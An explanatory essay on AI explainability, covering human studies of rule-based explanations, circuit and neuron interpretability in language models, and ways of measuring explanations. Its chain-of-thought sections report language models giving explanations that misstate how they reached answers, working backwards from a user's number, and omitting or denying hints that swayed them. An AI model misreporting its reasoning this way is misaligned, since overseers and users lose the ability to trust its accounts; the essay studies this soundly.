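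Participants chose a move in 15 positions before training and 15 afterwards. Each set had five positions they could win in one move, five in two and five in three. During training, everyone saw which of two moves was correct. One group also saw text and pictures explaining why. The researchers had adapted these explanations from rules learned by a program. Of 90 online participants, the researchers analysed 58 whose initial scores were close to average, 29 in each group.

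The explanations had no clear effect on how well players handled positions they could win in one move. For two-move wins, the group with explanations did better after training than the group without (p = 0.028; a gap at least this large would arise about 3 times in 100 if explanations made no difference). For three-move wins, the group with explanations did worse (p = 0.005), although the two groups had performed similarly before training. A smaller trial with students at the University of Bamberg found no significant effect, but its analysis included only nine students, two of whom had trained without explanations.

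The rules suggest why the results differed. A "pair" is two of a player's marks in a line whose third place is empty. To win in two moves, a player should make a move that creates two pairs, only one of which the opponent can block, and leaves the opponent with no pairs. To win in three, the player should create exactly one pair, wait for the opponent to break it up, and reach a position where the two-move rule applies. The player therefore has to remember the two-move rule while working through the three-move rule.

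### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues explain these results with a "cognitive window". The idea builds on Michie's earlier "human window", which covers what people can comprehend given the limits of the brain's memory and computing power. An explanation falls outside the cognitive window if it is too complex to learn or saves too little effort when people use it.

The limit on learning treats a person as searching through all the sets of rules that might be correct. The number of possible sets grows very quickly with the number of rules, and the researchers set the limit at:

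B = m^n × p^((1 + j) × n)

In this formula, *m* is the number of templates for the form of a rule, *p* is the number of basic concepts available, *j* is the largest number of conditions in a rule, and *n* is the largest number of rules that everyone in the group can take in. For the Bamberg students, the researchers used four templates, two concepts, two conditions and four rules, which gives a limit of 4⁴ × 2¹², or about a million possibilities. The three-move strategy needs seven rules when written out in full, which gives about 34 billion possibilities by the same formula. The researchers predict that a strategy over the limit will do harm, because people learn part of it and then play badly.

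The limit on effort concerns what people must keep in mind as they carry out a rule. The researchers count the symbols in each step. A noughts-and-crosses board counts as 10, one for each square and one for the board itself. They add up the counts for all the steps and compare the total with the total for solving the same problem from the basic rules of the game. If the learned rule's total isn't sufficiently lower, they predict no benefit.

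The three kinds of position fit these predictions. For a one-move win, the learned rule amounts to "find a move that wins", which any player would do anyway. For a two-move win, counting pairs saves the player from imagining every reply, and the rule is short enough to learn. The rule for a three-move win would also save effort, but it is too long to learn.

This is a sensible explanation, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers used what participants wrote about their strategies in the same experiment to estimate how many rules people could take in, so they set the limit and confirmed it with the same data. They also counted the lack of a significant benefit for one-move wins as support, although a sample of 58 could easily miss a small benefit. A stronger test would be to fix the limits in advance and predict which rules a new group would find helpful or harmful.

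### Teaching one thing before another

If people can take in only a few rules at a time, it might help to teach them in stages. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, asked people without programming experience to sort fruits by weight, using a balance that compared two fruits at a time. They also taught participants to merge two rows of fruit already in order. Merging is a step in merge sort, an efficient method that repeatedly combines short sorted lists into longer ones.

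Some participants learned to merge before they practised sorting, and the others practised sorting first. Within each order, half saw explanations of merging based on rules learned by a program. The researchers recruited 124 people and analysed the results of 79 whose scores on a pattern-reasoning test were close to average. These 79 made up three groups of 20 and one of 19. The researchers scored the final test by how closely each person's sequence matched the correct order.

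People who learned merging first sorted significantly better (p = 0.001), but the explanations did not significantly affect scores for merging or sorting. The researchers note that the explained method of merging was not much easier than what people would have done unaided, so the cognitive window predicts no benefit from explaining it.

Explanations may still have affected how people sorted. Of the 20 people who learned merging first with explanations, 7 used something like quicksort, another efficient method, in practice, and 13 did in the test. Their quicksort-like answers scored 0.83 on average, compared with 0.73 for their other answers. Of the 20 without explanations, 2 used something like merge sort in practice and 9 did in the test, but those answers were not significantly better than the rest. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because the researchers matched people's comparisons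 against 24 versions of sorting methods and singled out the clearest changes.

The effect of order has another possible cause. Everyone took the sorting test last, so people who practised sorting first then practised merging before the test, while those who practised merging first went straight from sorting practice to the test. The merging-first group's better scores may partly reflect fresher practice. The researchers acknowledge that they could not rule out effects of this kind.

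### Explanations written by language models

In the earlier studies, experts hand-wrote templates to turn learned rules into plain language. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) tried to automate this work. A program learned rules for finding a faulty part in an electrical circuit, two language models described the rules, and another combined the descriptions into an explanation.

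The strategy was to choose the test that rules out the most possibilities. If any one of eight parts could be faulty, a test that splits them into two groups of four gives one bit of information, because either result rules out half of them. A test that separates one part from the other seven gives only about 0.54 bits on average. The researchers scored people's choices by this measure, first on circuits and then on two related problems, finding a blockage in water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list.

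Three language models rated the automated explanations above the handwritten templates from the game and sorting studies, and generally above explanations that a single model had written directly from the rules. The researchers checked the top quarter themselves before choosing which to use. For one task, they found that other high-scoring explanations made a critical error by ignoring how the circuit was connected.

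The researchers recruited 150 people and analysed results from 144. Of these, 40 learned from examples and feedback alone, 62 also received the automated explanations, and 42 received short explanations written by experts. The groups did not differ significantly on circuits (p = 0.32), pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41). By Michie's criterion, the system had not taught people anything they couldn't learn by themselves.

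The researchers then looked separately at the 56 people who had done well on their first test question. In this group, the short expert explanations led to better results on circuits than self-study or the automated explanations, which were no better than self-study. The researchers suggest that the automated explanations were too long for the task, and that the judges did not penalise this. Their suggestion is plausible, but they had not planned this comparison, and one question is a rough measure of ability.

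The study's models were from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well write better explanations. But a college couldn't tell whether they do from a language model's ratings, because high ratings in this study came with no measurable benefit to learners.

### Do people prefer short rules?

The cognitive window favours short rules, and developers often assume that people prefer them too. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, showed 258 online workers pairs of rules and asked which was more plausible. The two rules usually differed in length, but the data supported them about equally well. In one pair about edible mushrooms, one rule used only smell, while the other combined gill size, stalk surface, number of rings and spore colour.

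The researchers collected 1,002 judgments on 158 pairs. They measured the link between a rule's length and its plausibility on a scale from −1 (people always favoured the shorter rule) to 1 (they always favoured the longer one).

| Subject of the rules | Link between length and plausibility | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Poisonous and edible mushrooms | 0.37 | Yes |
| Quality of life in cities | 0.20 | Yes |
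| Traffic accidents by country | 0.05 | No |
| Film ratings | −0.01 | No |

Some people may have misread the word "and". Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party invites both groups, but a rule about students who have missed assignments *and* failed quizzes covers only those who have done both. The researchers repeated the test with extra questions to screen out people who made this mistake. The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities and fell to 0.28 for mushrooms, where it remained significant.

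In another test, the researchers told people how often each film rule was right and how many films it covered. People favoured rules with a higher percentage of correct predictions, but the number of films made no significant difference. A teacher with the same habit might prefer a rule that was right about 19 of 20 students to one that was right about 1,800 of 2,000, although 20 students provide much weaker evidence.

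Fürnkranz and colleagues asked people which rules seemed plausible, not whether they could use them, so none of this contradicts the cognitive window. They cite Huysmans and colleagues (2011), who found that people answered questions less accurately and more slowly with larger models. A longer rule may therefore be both more convincing and harder to apply. A supplier that lets teachers vote on which rules to display may end up with rules the teachers cannot use.

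### What people want to know when they ask why

Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reviews research in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another. Miller argues that everyday explanations are contrastive, selective and social, and that AI researchers had largely relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation.

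An explanation is *contrastive* if it accounts for why one thing happened instead of another. Suppose Ana's teacher asks why the original formula flagged Ana but not Ben, who also missed three assignments and wrote one post but failed no quizzes. Ben has 9 + 0 − 1 = 8 points and Ana has 12, so the answer is her two failed quizzes. Cara failed two quizzes and wrote one post but missed no assignments, which gives her 0 + 4 − 1 = 3 points. If the teacher asks why the formula flagged Ana but not Cara, the answer is Ana's missed assignments. Both answers are true, but which one is useful depends on whether the teacher is comparing Ana with Ben or with Cara.

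Explanations are *selective* because people mention one or two causes out of many, often an unusual event or something a person could have done differently. Ana's enrolment in the course is also a cause of her flag, but nobody would mention it. Miller adds that causes usually make better explanations than probabilities. A teacher who knows that most students with this record fail may still not know why Ana is in trouble.

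Explanations are *social* because they are part of a conversation, in which the explainer adjusts to what the listener already knows. A teacher who set the quizzes needs less detail about them than a new tutor does, and either may want to ask a follow-up question. A fixed bar chart gives them both the same information and no way to ask questions.

Miller's account helps explain why a correct explanation can leave people unsatisfied. But it describes how people explain things, and they often choose badly which causes to focus on. A teacher who expects lazy students to fail may accept "she missed three assignments" as the reason a student failed and never ask about the quizzes.

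### One test or several abilities?

A score on one task may be too narrow a measure of understanding. Fürnkranz and colleagues give the example of a rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones. Anyone could apply this rule perfectly without being able to say why it should hold. For a similar reason, Kovalerchuk and colleagues call a model "explained" only if an expert accepts it based on both its accuracy and knowledge from outside the data.

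Participants in the Island Game study also described in writing the strategies behind some of their moves, mainly wrong or slow ones. Nobody described the strategy for a three-move win well, yet the online participants had chosen the correct move in about half of the positions they wrote about. Some of those correct moves may have been guesses, and others may have come from a skill that participants couldn't put into words.

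In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) propose treating understanding as a set of abilities, in six groups: recognizing, assessing, predicting, intervening, explaining and designing. Which of these matter depends on the person and the purpose. In their main example, an AI system ranks job applicants. A rejected applicant wants to understand one decision, the hiring manager may need to know how the system generally uses applicants' information, and a developer has to understand the code.

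At Ana's college, a teacher who can predict what the system does could tell whether it would flag a new student. Intervening might mean finding a change that would remove Ana's flag, and assessing might mean judging whether the flag was fair. Tests of comprehensibility mainly measure prediction. A teacher could get full marks on such a test by using the rule that students who miss five assignments are likely to pass, without realising that they pass because the college gives them tutors.

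Baskar and colleagues count an explanation as intelligible to a person if it improves the person's performance, or if the person confirms or refutes it. In one of their examples, a system classified a chest X-ray as not showing Covid and listed its reasons. A senior radiologist objected that the explanation failed to mention a cloudy area in the upper right lung that was consistent with the disease. The radiologist learned nothing from the system, so a test of performance would have shown no improvement. But the objection showed that the explanation was clear enough to criticise. Confirmation is weaker evidence of understanding, since people can agree with something they have not understood.

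A defender of Michie could reply that a performance test is at least hard to fake. Asking teachers whether they understand the system would be a poor substitute, because people consistently overestimate how well they understand everyday objects, as Rozenblit and Keil found in research cited by Speith and colleagues. Researchers can also broaden performance tests, as the 2025 study did by testing people on pipes and lists after they had trained on circuits.

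The two approaches are compatible, because each ability can have its own performance test. But the results may conflict. One explanation might help teachers predict flags while another helps them spot unfair ones, and someone has to decide which ability matters more. If a college expects its teachers to overrule bad flags, it should include some in the test, because a teacher who has only memorised the rule will agree with all of them.

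## Which conceptions of explainability apply to large language models?

Suppose Ana's college replaces its warning system with a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. A teacher pastes in Ana's record and asks whether she is likely to fail. The model outputs "yes" and a paragraph of fluent reasons. The college could look for an explanation in the model's internal calculations or rely on the text the model generates about its answer.

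A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It turns each token of the text so far into a list of numbers and passes these lists through dozens of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between positions in the text, and a block of neurons then works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Some companies publish their models' parameters, usually called weights. Anyone can download the eight billion weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model from Meta. These weights are no longer secret, but the model's size still makes it opaque to nearly everyone.

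### Neurons, features and circuits

Neurons are the network's calculating units, and the number a neuron produces is its activation. The simplest way to study a neuron is to collect the inputs that activate it strongly and see what they have in common. Early attempts often failed because many neurons responded to things that seemed unrelated. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept cannot have its own neuron.

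Researchers responded by training a second network to describe the first one's activity in terms of *features*. Here, a feature is a pattern of internal activity, often matching a concept such as Texas, rather than an input such as missed assignments. A *circuit* is a set of neurons or features, and the connections between them, that produces a particular behaviour.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They built a replacement model in which 30 million features replace the original neurons. For a given prompt, they calculated how much each feature contributed to the output and to other features. They dropped the features that contributed little and grouped the rest by hand under labels such as "Texas". The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps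 between the prompt and the answer.

Because the replacement model only approximates Claude, the graph is a hypothesis. The researchers tested it by intervening in Claude itself, turning features up or down and checking whether the output changed as the graph predicted. Ana's teacher could run a similar test from outside by changing her record and running the model again. An intervention instead changes a step in the middle of the calculation while the record stays the same.

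### How a model finds the capital of Texas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have reproduced the ending of a similar sentence from its training data.

In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated others that push the model towards naming a capital city. Together, these features and the Texas features promoted "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut operating alongside the two steps.

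They then suppressed each group of features in turn. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the ones for naming a capital, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model continue with something other than a capital.

In the most convincing test, the researchers ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas to find which features represented California. They then went back to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. If the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, swapping the Texas features for the California ones should not have produced the capital of California.

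Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the example in an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, without a replacement network. They traced the answer to 257 neurons, then picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that the Anthropic researchers had found. Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer for every group except the one for the general idea of a "state". Across 50 questions of this type, they could usually change the answer from the capital to the state by adjusting a single neuron.

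The same steps were found in a different model, which carried them out with different parts, so the result is much harder to dismiss as a product of the method. However, the researchers knew which six groups they were looking for when they chose the 23 neurons, and the other 234 also contributed to the answer.

### Scoring a circuit

Arora and colleagues also measured how much of a behaviour a circuit accounts for. In one of their tasks, the model has to continue "The parents" with "are" and not "is". The researchers record how strongly it prefers the correct verb. Then they replace the activation of every neuron outside the circuit with its average over many sentences, so that only the circuit still responds to this particular sentence, and measure the preference again. The circuit's faithfulness is:

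faithfulness = (circuit alone − all neurons averaged) / (whole model − all neurons averaged)

Suppose the whole model scores "are" 6 points above the alternative, the circuit alone 5.5 points above, and a model with every neuron averaged 1 point above. Subtracting that 1 point from the other two gaps gives the circuit a faithfulness of 4.5 / 5 = 0.9. The researchers also run the reverse test, averaging only the circuit. If the gap falls to 1.5 points, the same formula gives 0.5 / 5 = 0.1, so little of the behaviour survives without the circuit.

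On these grammar tasks, circuits of about 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons came close to the ideal scores of 1 and 0. Post-hoc bar charts are rarely tested this directly. But the scores apply to one narrow behaviour, and choosing between "is" and "are" is much simpler than judging whether a student will fail.

### Are single neurons already readable?

If neurons mix unrelated concepts, researchers need a replacement model before they can interpret the original, and the replacement's errors carry over into their interpretation. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that replacement models are mostly unnecessary. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

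In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". By this count, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models.

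On this account, much of the apparent mixing comes from neurons whose functions have expanded from a single starting point. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy" and came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last examples would think them unrelated. As Cammarata acknowledges, the 90% figure therefore depends on what counts as one function and on how weak an activation has to be before the researcher ignores it.

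In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active for questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases, because the tool is called John the Ripper. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

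This result supports Cammarata's general view but does not confirm the 90% figure, because Cammarata counted jobs per pole, while Shone and Dunlap counted concepts per occasion. A neuron that added "John" on one occasion and "quiz" on another would have two jobs by the first measure but would still pass the second. Shone and Dunlap also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact, so a person could interpret them individually but would have to interpret many.

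*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study to Cammarata's essay, tested how much of a model's neural activity matters at any moment. It used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen sub-networks raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given the description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage. But the comparison passages were random text, which makes the task fairly easy. The description "Colorado" would separate passages about Colorado from most others, even if it missed half of what the neuron did. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely mixed.

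In one detailed reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group writing as inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in error and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The group has not yet tested the 90% claim.

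Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two. A model passes a running total of its layers' results from each layer to the next. Linsefors expects concepts to share space in this total, where there is more need for compression, but not in the neurons, because sharing space everywhere would cause too much interference. If this is right, researchers could read neurons directly but still have trouble interpreting the running total.

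The 2026 evidence makes it likely that individual neurons are much more readable than most researchers thought in 2023. But even if every neuron had a correct label, a list of them would not explain an answer. By inneratom-ai's count, accounting for a single token from the largest Gemma 3 model would take hundreds of thousands of labels. It is also unclear how far the findings extend beyond open models. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the techniques work on models whose designs are not public, but expects at least some of them to transfer.

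### How much these accounts cover, and who can read them

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing, and the published examples come from these successful cases. The method also takes the attention steps as given. For Ana's record, a graph might show that the line about missed assignments contributed to the answer, but not why the model attended to that line rather than another.

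Two medical examples from the same research show how uneven the results can be. In the first, the researchers described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right abdomen, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. The graph contained features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although the prompt did not contain the word. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about a reduced appetite, which fits the main alternative diagnosis, a gallbladder or bile-duct disorder. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) compares this to a doctor weighing competing diagnoses, but notes that the graph is only an approximate reconstruction of the model.

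In the second example, a man had swollen ankles and was short of breath, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. A doctor might ask this to distinguish heart failure from a blocked artery. The researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model had compared the two conditions or had arrived at the question in some other way.

Researchers can also find structure that isn't there. In one study, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions, because it ran so many comparisons that some gave positive results by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025), named after that study, warns that several interpretability methods, including some that use interventions, can produce plausible explanations of networks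 with random weights. It argues that researchers should test each finding against a specific alternative account of what the network is doing. The California swap comes close to this standard, because memorisation and two-step reasoning lead to different predictions.

Very few people can read these accounts. Tracing a circuit requires access to the model's weights, so Ana's college could not do it for most commercial models. Lindsey and colleagues admit that their interface for exploring the graphs takes time to master. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their follow-up, *ADAG* (2026), groups the neurons automatically and has a language model describe each group. This saves work, but the reader has to trust one language model's description of another.

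Part of Claude became interpretable, in Doran and colleagues' sense, to the researchers who made the Dallas graph, at least for one sentence. A teacher who saw only the finished diagram would have something closer to what Doran and colleagues call a comprehensible system, because the teacher would see a few labels and couldn't check their accuracy. Rudin's objection to explanations based on imitations also applies to the diagram, because it comes from a replacement model. The interventions partly answer this objection because the researchers carried them out on Claude itself.

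According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team used to be a full understanding of how neural networks work. Over the past year, the team has moved towards research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at other levels of detail.

### Reasoning before the answer, explanation after it

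A language model is a comprehensible system because anyone can read what it writes about its own answer. How much that text reveals about the model depends partly on when the model wrote it.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice known as chain of thought. The model calculates each new token from the text so far, including this reasoning. If it writes "three missed assignments, two failed quizzes, so both problems are present", those words can affect its verdict on Ana. If the teacher asks "why?" only after the verdict, the reply cannot have affected it. The model then generates a plausible-sounding post-hoc explanation from text that already includes its answer.

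Lindsey and colleagues found a clear mismatch of this second kind in simple arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by two parallel routes. One estimated the rough size of the total, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. That method is correct and the explanation would help a pupil, but the model had not used it to get the answer.

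Written reasoning can mislead in the same way, even though the model produces it before the answer. In another test, the researchers asked for a result based on the cosine of a large number, which the model could not compute, and mentioned that they had got 4 by hand. The model wrote out a calculation that arrived at 4. The attribution graph showed that it had worked backwards from the 4 in the question, choosing a value for the cosine that would give that result. A reader who saw only the written steps would have thought the model had checked the user's answer.

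Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, suggest one reason for such gaps. They found that a model can put into words only a privileged part of its internal activity, and that a much larger volume of processing is automatic. They also found internal reasoning that never appeared in the output. A model might therefore give an incomplete account even if nothing in its training encouraged it to please the reader.

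### Planting a hint

Researchers can test a model's written reasoning without examining its internals. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change. Researchers then check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. Miles Turpin and colleagues used an early form of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their written reasoning supported those choices with arguments about the subject.

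In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test on models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. Both models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left out the hint, so length is not a reliable sign that the reasoning discloses what influenced the answer.

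William Walden extended this work in 2026 by asking models directly about unusual content in the prompt. Some denied relying on hints they were allowed to use, even though the change in their answers showed that they had. A denial is worse than an omission because a follow-up question may not reveal the truth either. If a teacher asked whether a note about Ana's family had influenced the verdict, the model could say "no" even if it had.

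The test shows only that the reasoning left out one influence, and the rest of what the model wrote may still be accurate. The result also may not apply to problems that require several steps, because a hint like "the professor favours C" takes no working out and the model can use it without writing anything down.

### Predicting the model's next answer

An incomplete explanation may still help people anticipate what a model will do. To measure this, researchers show a reader a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then ask the reader to predict the model's answers to changed versions of the question. If readers predict better with the explanation than without it, the explanation contained information about the model.

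Suppose the model flags Ana and writes that her missed assignments were decisive and her forum posts made no difference. A teacher reading this would predict that the model would still flag Ana if she had ten posts instead of one. The college can test that prediction by changing the record and running the model again. Unlike Lipton's simulatability, this test doesn't require the teacher to calculate anything.

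An early study, *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) by Yanda Chen and colleagues, found that the predictions people drew from models' explanations were often wrong, and that more plausible explanations did not lead to more accurate predictions. In 2025, Harry Mayne and colleagues asked models to name a change to the input that would alter their own answer. The models tended to propose changes much larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest change that would work, they often proposed one too small to alter the answer. If Ana asked such a model how to avoid a flag, it might tell her to change more than she needed to, or too little to avoid the flag.

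A larger study by Mayne and colleagues, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), was more encouraging. It covered 18 models and 7,000 changed questions about health, business and ethics. The researchers expressed the benefit of an explanation as a share of the improvement that was possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If readers correctly predict 70% of a model's answers without an explanation and 76% with one, the gain is 0.06 / 0.30, or 20%. The models' explanations produced gains of between 11% and 37%. They were also more useful than other models' explanations of the same answers, even when those models were stronger. This is evidence that a model's explanation draws on something about itself that an outside observer cannot easily infer. However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were badly misleading, and a teacher who read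 one would have no obvious way to tell. Language models made the predictions in place of human readers, so teachers might gain more or less.

### Fluent stories or useful evidence?

Some researchers regard a model's self-explanations as merely plausible. Chirag Agarwal and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers train models to write answers people find convincing, and that nothing in this process requires the explanations to be faithful. The arithmetic example and the hint tests support this argument, as does the experiment on circuit faults described earlier, in which language models gave high ratings to explanations that taught people nothing measurable.

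Others think the hint tests are too pessimistic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that written reasoning is most informative when a model cannot solve the problem without it. The researchers replaced the simple hints with ones that took several steps to decode. When a model needed to write out those steps to use the hint, its reasoning almost always showed that it had used the hint. A person multiplying two long numbers on paper leaves a similar record because they need to write down the intermediate results.

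The two views are easier to reconcile than they appear because they mostly concern different cases. A model could reach a yes-or-no verdict on Ana without writing out any steps, so the reasons it gives deserve little trust on their own. If the college asked the model to add up 40 weeks of attendance records under complicated rules, the written working would be much better evidence of how it got the total, especially if changing a line of the working changed the answer.

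A problem's difficulty does not guarantee that the written reasoning is informative, though. The cosine problem was too hard for the model to solve without written steps, but the steps it wrote did not solve the problem either. They only led to the number the user had supplied. Written reasoning is informative when the answer depends on the steps, and a reader cannot always tell from the text whether it does. Fewer problems now require written steps, because recent models more often solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

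In interviews by Dhaini and colleagues, people who work with language systems said they wanted explanations that are both faithful and simple, and 73% reported low satisfaction with the methods they used. A traced and tested circuit is more faithful than a model's own explanation, but few people can obtain or read one. A model's own explanation is simple, and the 2026 results suggest that it usually contains some information about the model. Ana's college could find out how much, without access to the model's weights, by changing a few dozen old records, asking its teachers to predict the model's answers with and without the model's explanations, and counting how often they were right.

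## How is explainability measured, and why do the measures disagree?

A college could measure an explanation by counting how often teachers correctly predict the model's answers. It could also count the model's parts, check whether the explanation matches the model, or ask teachers how well they feel they understand the model. The system that does best on one test often does not do best on another, and a supplier can usually find a test that its product passes.

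### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests by who takes part and what they do. In an *application-grounded* test, the intended users do their real work. For example, tutors at Ana's college might use the warning system for a term while researchers record how many struggling students the tutors help in time. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of software that offers homework hints, which researchers can judge by whether students do better on a later test, and also recommend comparing the system's explanations with ones written by people for the same task. Application-grounded testing requires the fewest assumptions because it measures what the college wants. However, it is slow and expensive, and the result may not hold at another college.

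A *human-grounded* test uses a simpler task, often with non-experts. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict a model's output from an input and an explanation, or say what would have to change to get a different output. The researcher has to assume that the simpler task keeps whatever makes the real task difficult.

A *functionally grounded* test has no human participants. The researcher calculates a stand-in for understanding, such as the number of rules in a model. This makes sense only if earlier experiments with people have shown that the stand-in works, although Doshi-Velez and Kim also accept such tests for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical. A stand-in that seems reasonable can still be a poor measure of understanding. For example, the survey by Virgolin and colleagues suggests that shortening formulas alone would do little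 to make them easier to understand.

Doshi-Velez and Kim left open how to connect the three levels. They proposed a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns, and people's performance in each cell. Patterns in the table might show which cheap tests predict success on which tasks. But they acknowledged that the table would be expensive to build, since every cell needs an experiment in a real application.

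### What each measure counts

Each sense of "explainable" has its own usual measures:

| What the researcher wants to measure | Measure | How to compute it | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Model size | Count the parameters, rules or branches | Nobody |
| Interpretability | Simulation accuracy | Show people the model and an input, and count how often they work out the output | People on a simplified task |
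| Faithfulness of a post-hoc explanation | Faithfulness score | Compare the explanation's predictions with the model's, or change the features it names and run the model again | Nobody |
| Measured comprehensibility | Performance on new cases | Let people study what the system learned, take it away, and count their correct answers | People on a simplified or real task |
| Satisfaction and felt understanding | Rating scale | Average people's agreement with statements about the system, often from 1 to 5 | People on a simplified or real task |

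Rating scales vary a great deal. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) lists standard questionnaires, such as NASA-TLX for mental workload, alongside scales that researchers developed themselves. A score of 4 on one of these researcher-developed scales may mean something quite different from a 4 on another.

Faithfulness scores vary too. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) collects 29 automated ways to evaluate explanations, many of which check some aspect of how well an explanation matches its model. Three of them are easy to work out by hand for Ana's warning system.

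### Three versions of the warning system

Suppose a supplier offers the college three versions. The first prints the original points formula. The second uses the model with the 4-point bonus for falling behind in two ways at once. It hides the formula and shows the SHAP values as a bar chart, with 8 points for Ana's missed assignments, 4 for her failed quizzes and 1 for her forum posts. The third uses the same hidden model, but a language model writes the explanation: "Ana has drifted away from the course. She rarely posts in the forum, and her quiz results are suffering."

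*Fidelity* is the share of cases in which an explanation and the model give the same answer. We can measure it on the eight records from the earlier calculations, which mix Ana's values with the reference student's (one missed assignment, one failed quiz and two posts). If we add the chart's points to the reference student's score of 3, the totals agree with the model about whether to flag the student in seven of the eight records. We have to turn the written account into a rule before we can score it. If that rule is "flag students with two failed quizzes and only one post", it agrees with the model in five of the eight.

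A *deletion check* replaces the features an explanation names and asks whether the decision changes, as it should if those features mattered. A *preservation check* keeps only those features and asks whether the decision stays the same. The chart's two longest bars pass both checks. The written account passes the deletion check, because replacing Ana's quiz results and posts lowers her score from 16 to 9 and removes the flag. But it fails the preservation check, because keeping those two values and replacing her missed assignments lowers her score to 6, which also removes the flag. A supplier could truthfully report that the account had passed a faithfulness test and leave out the one it failed. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that such tests check different things and that none covers all of faithfulness, which has led to long disputes about whether particular methods are faithful.

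The first two rows of the next table come from the formulas. The other three are invented to show what could happen if the college tested each version on its teachers.

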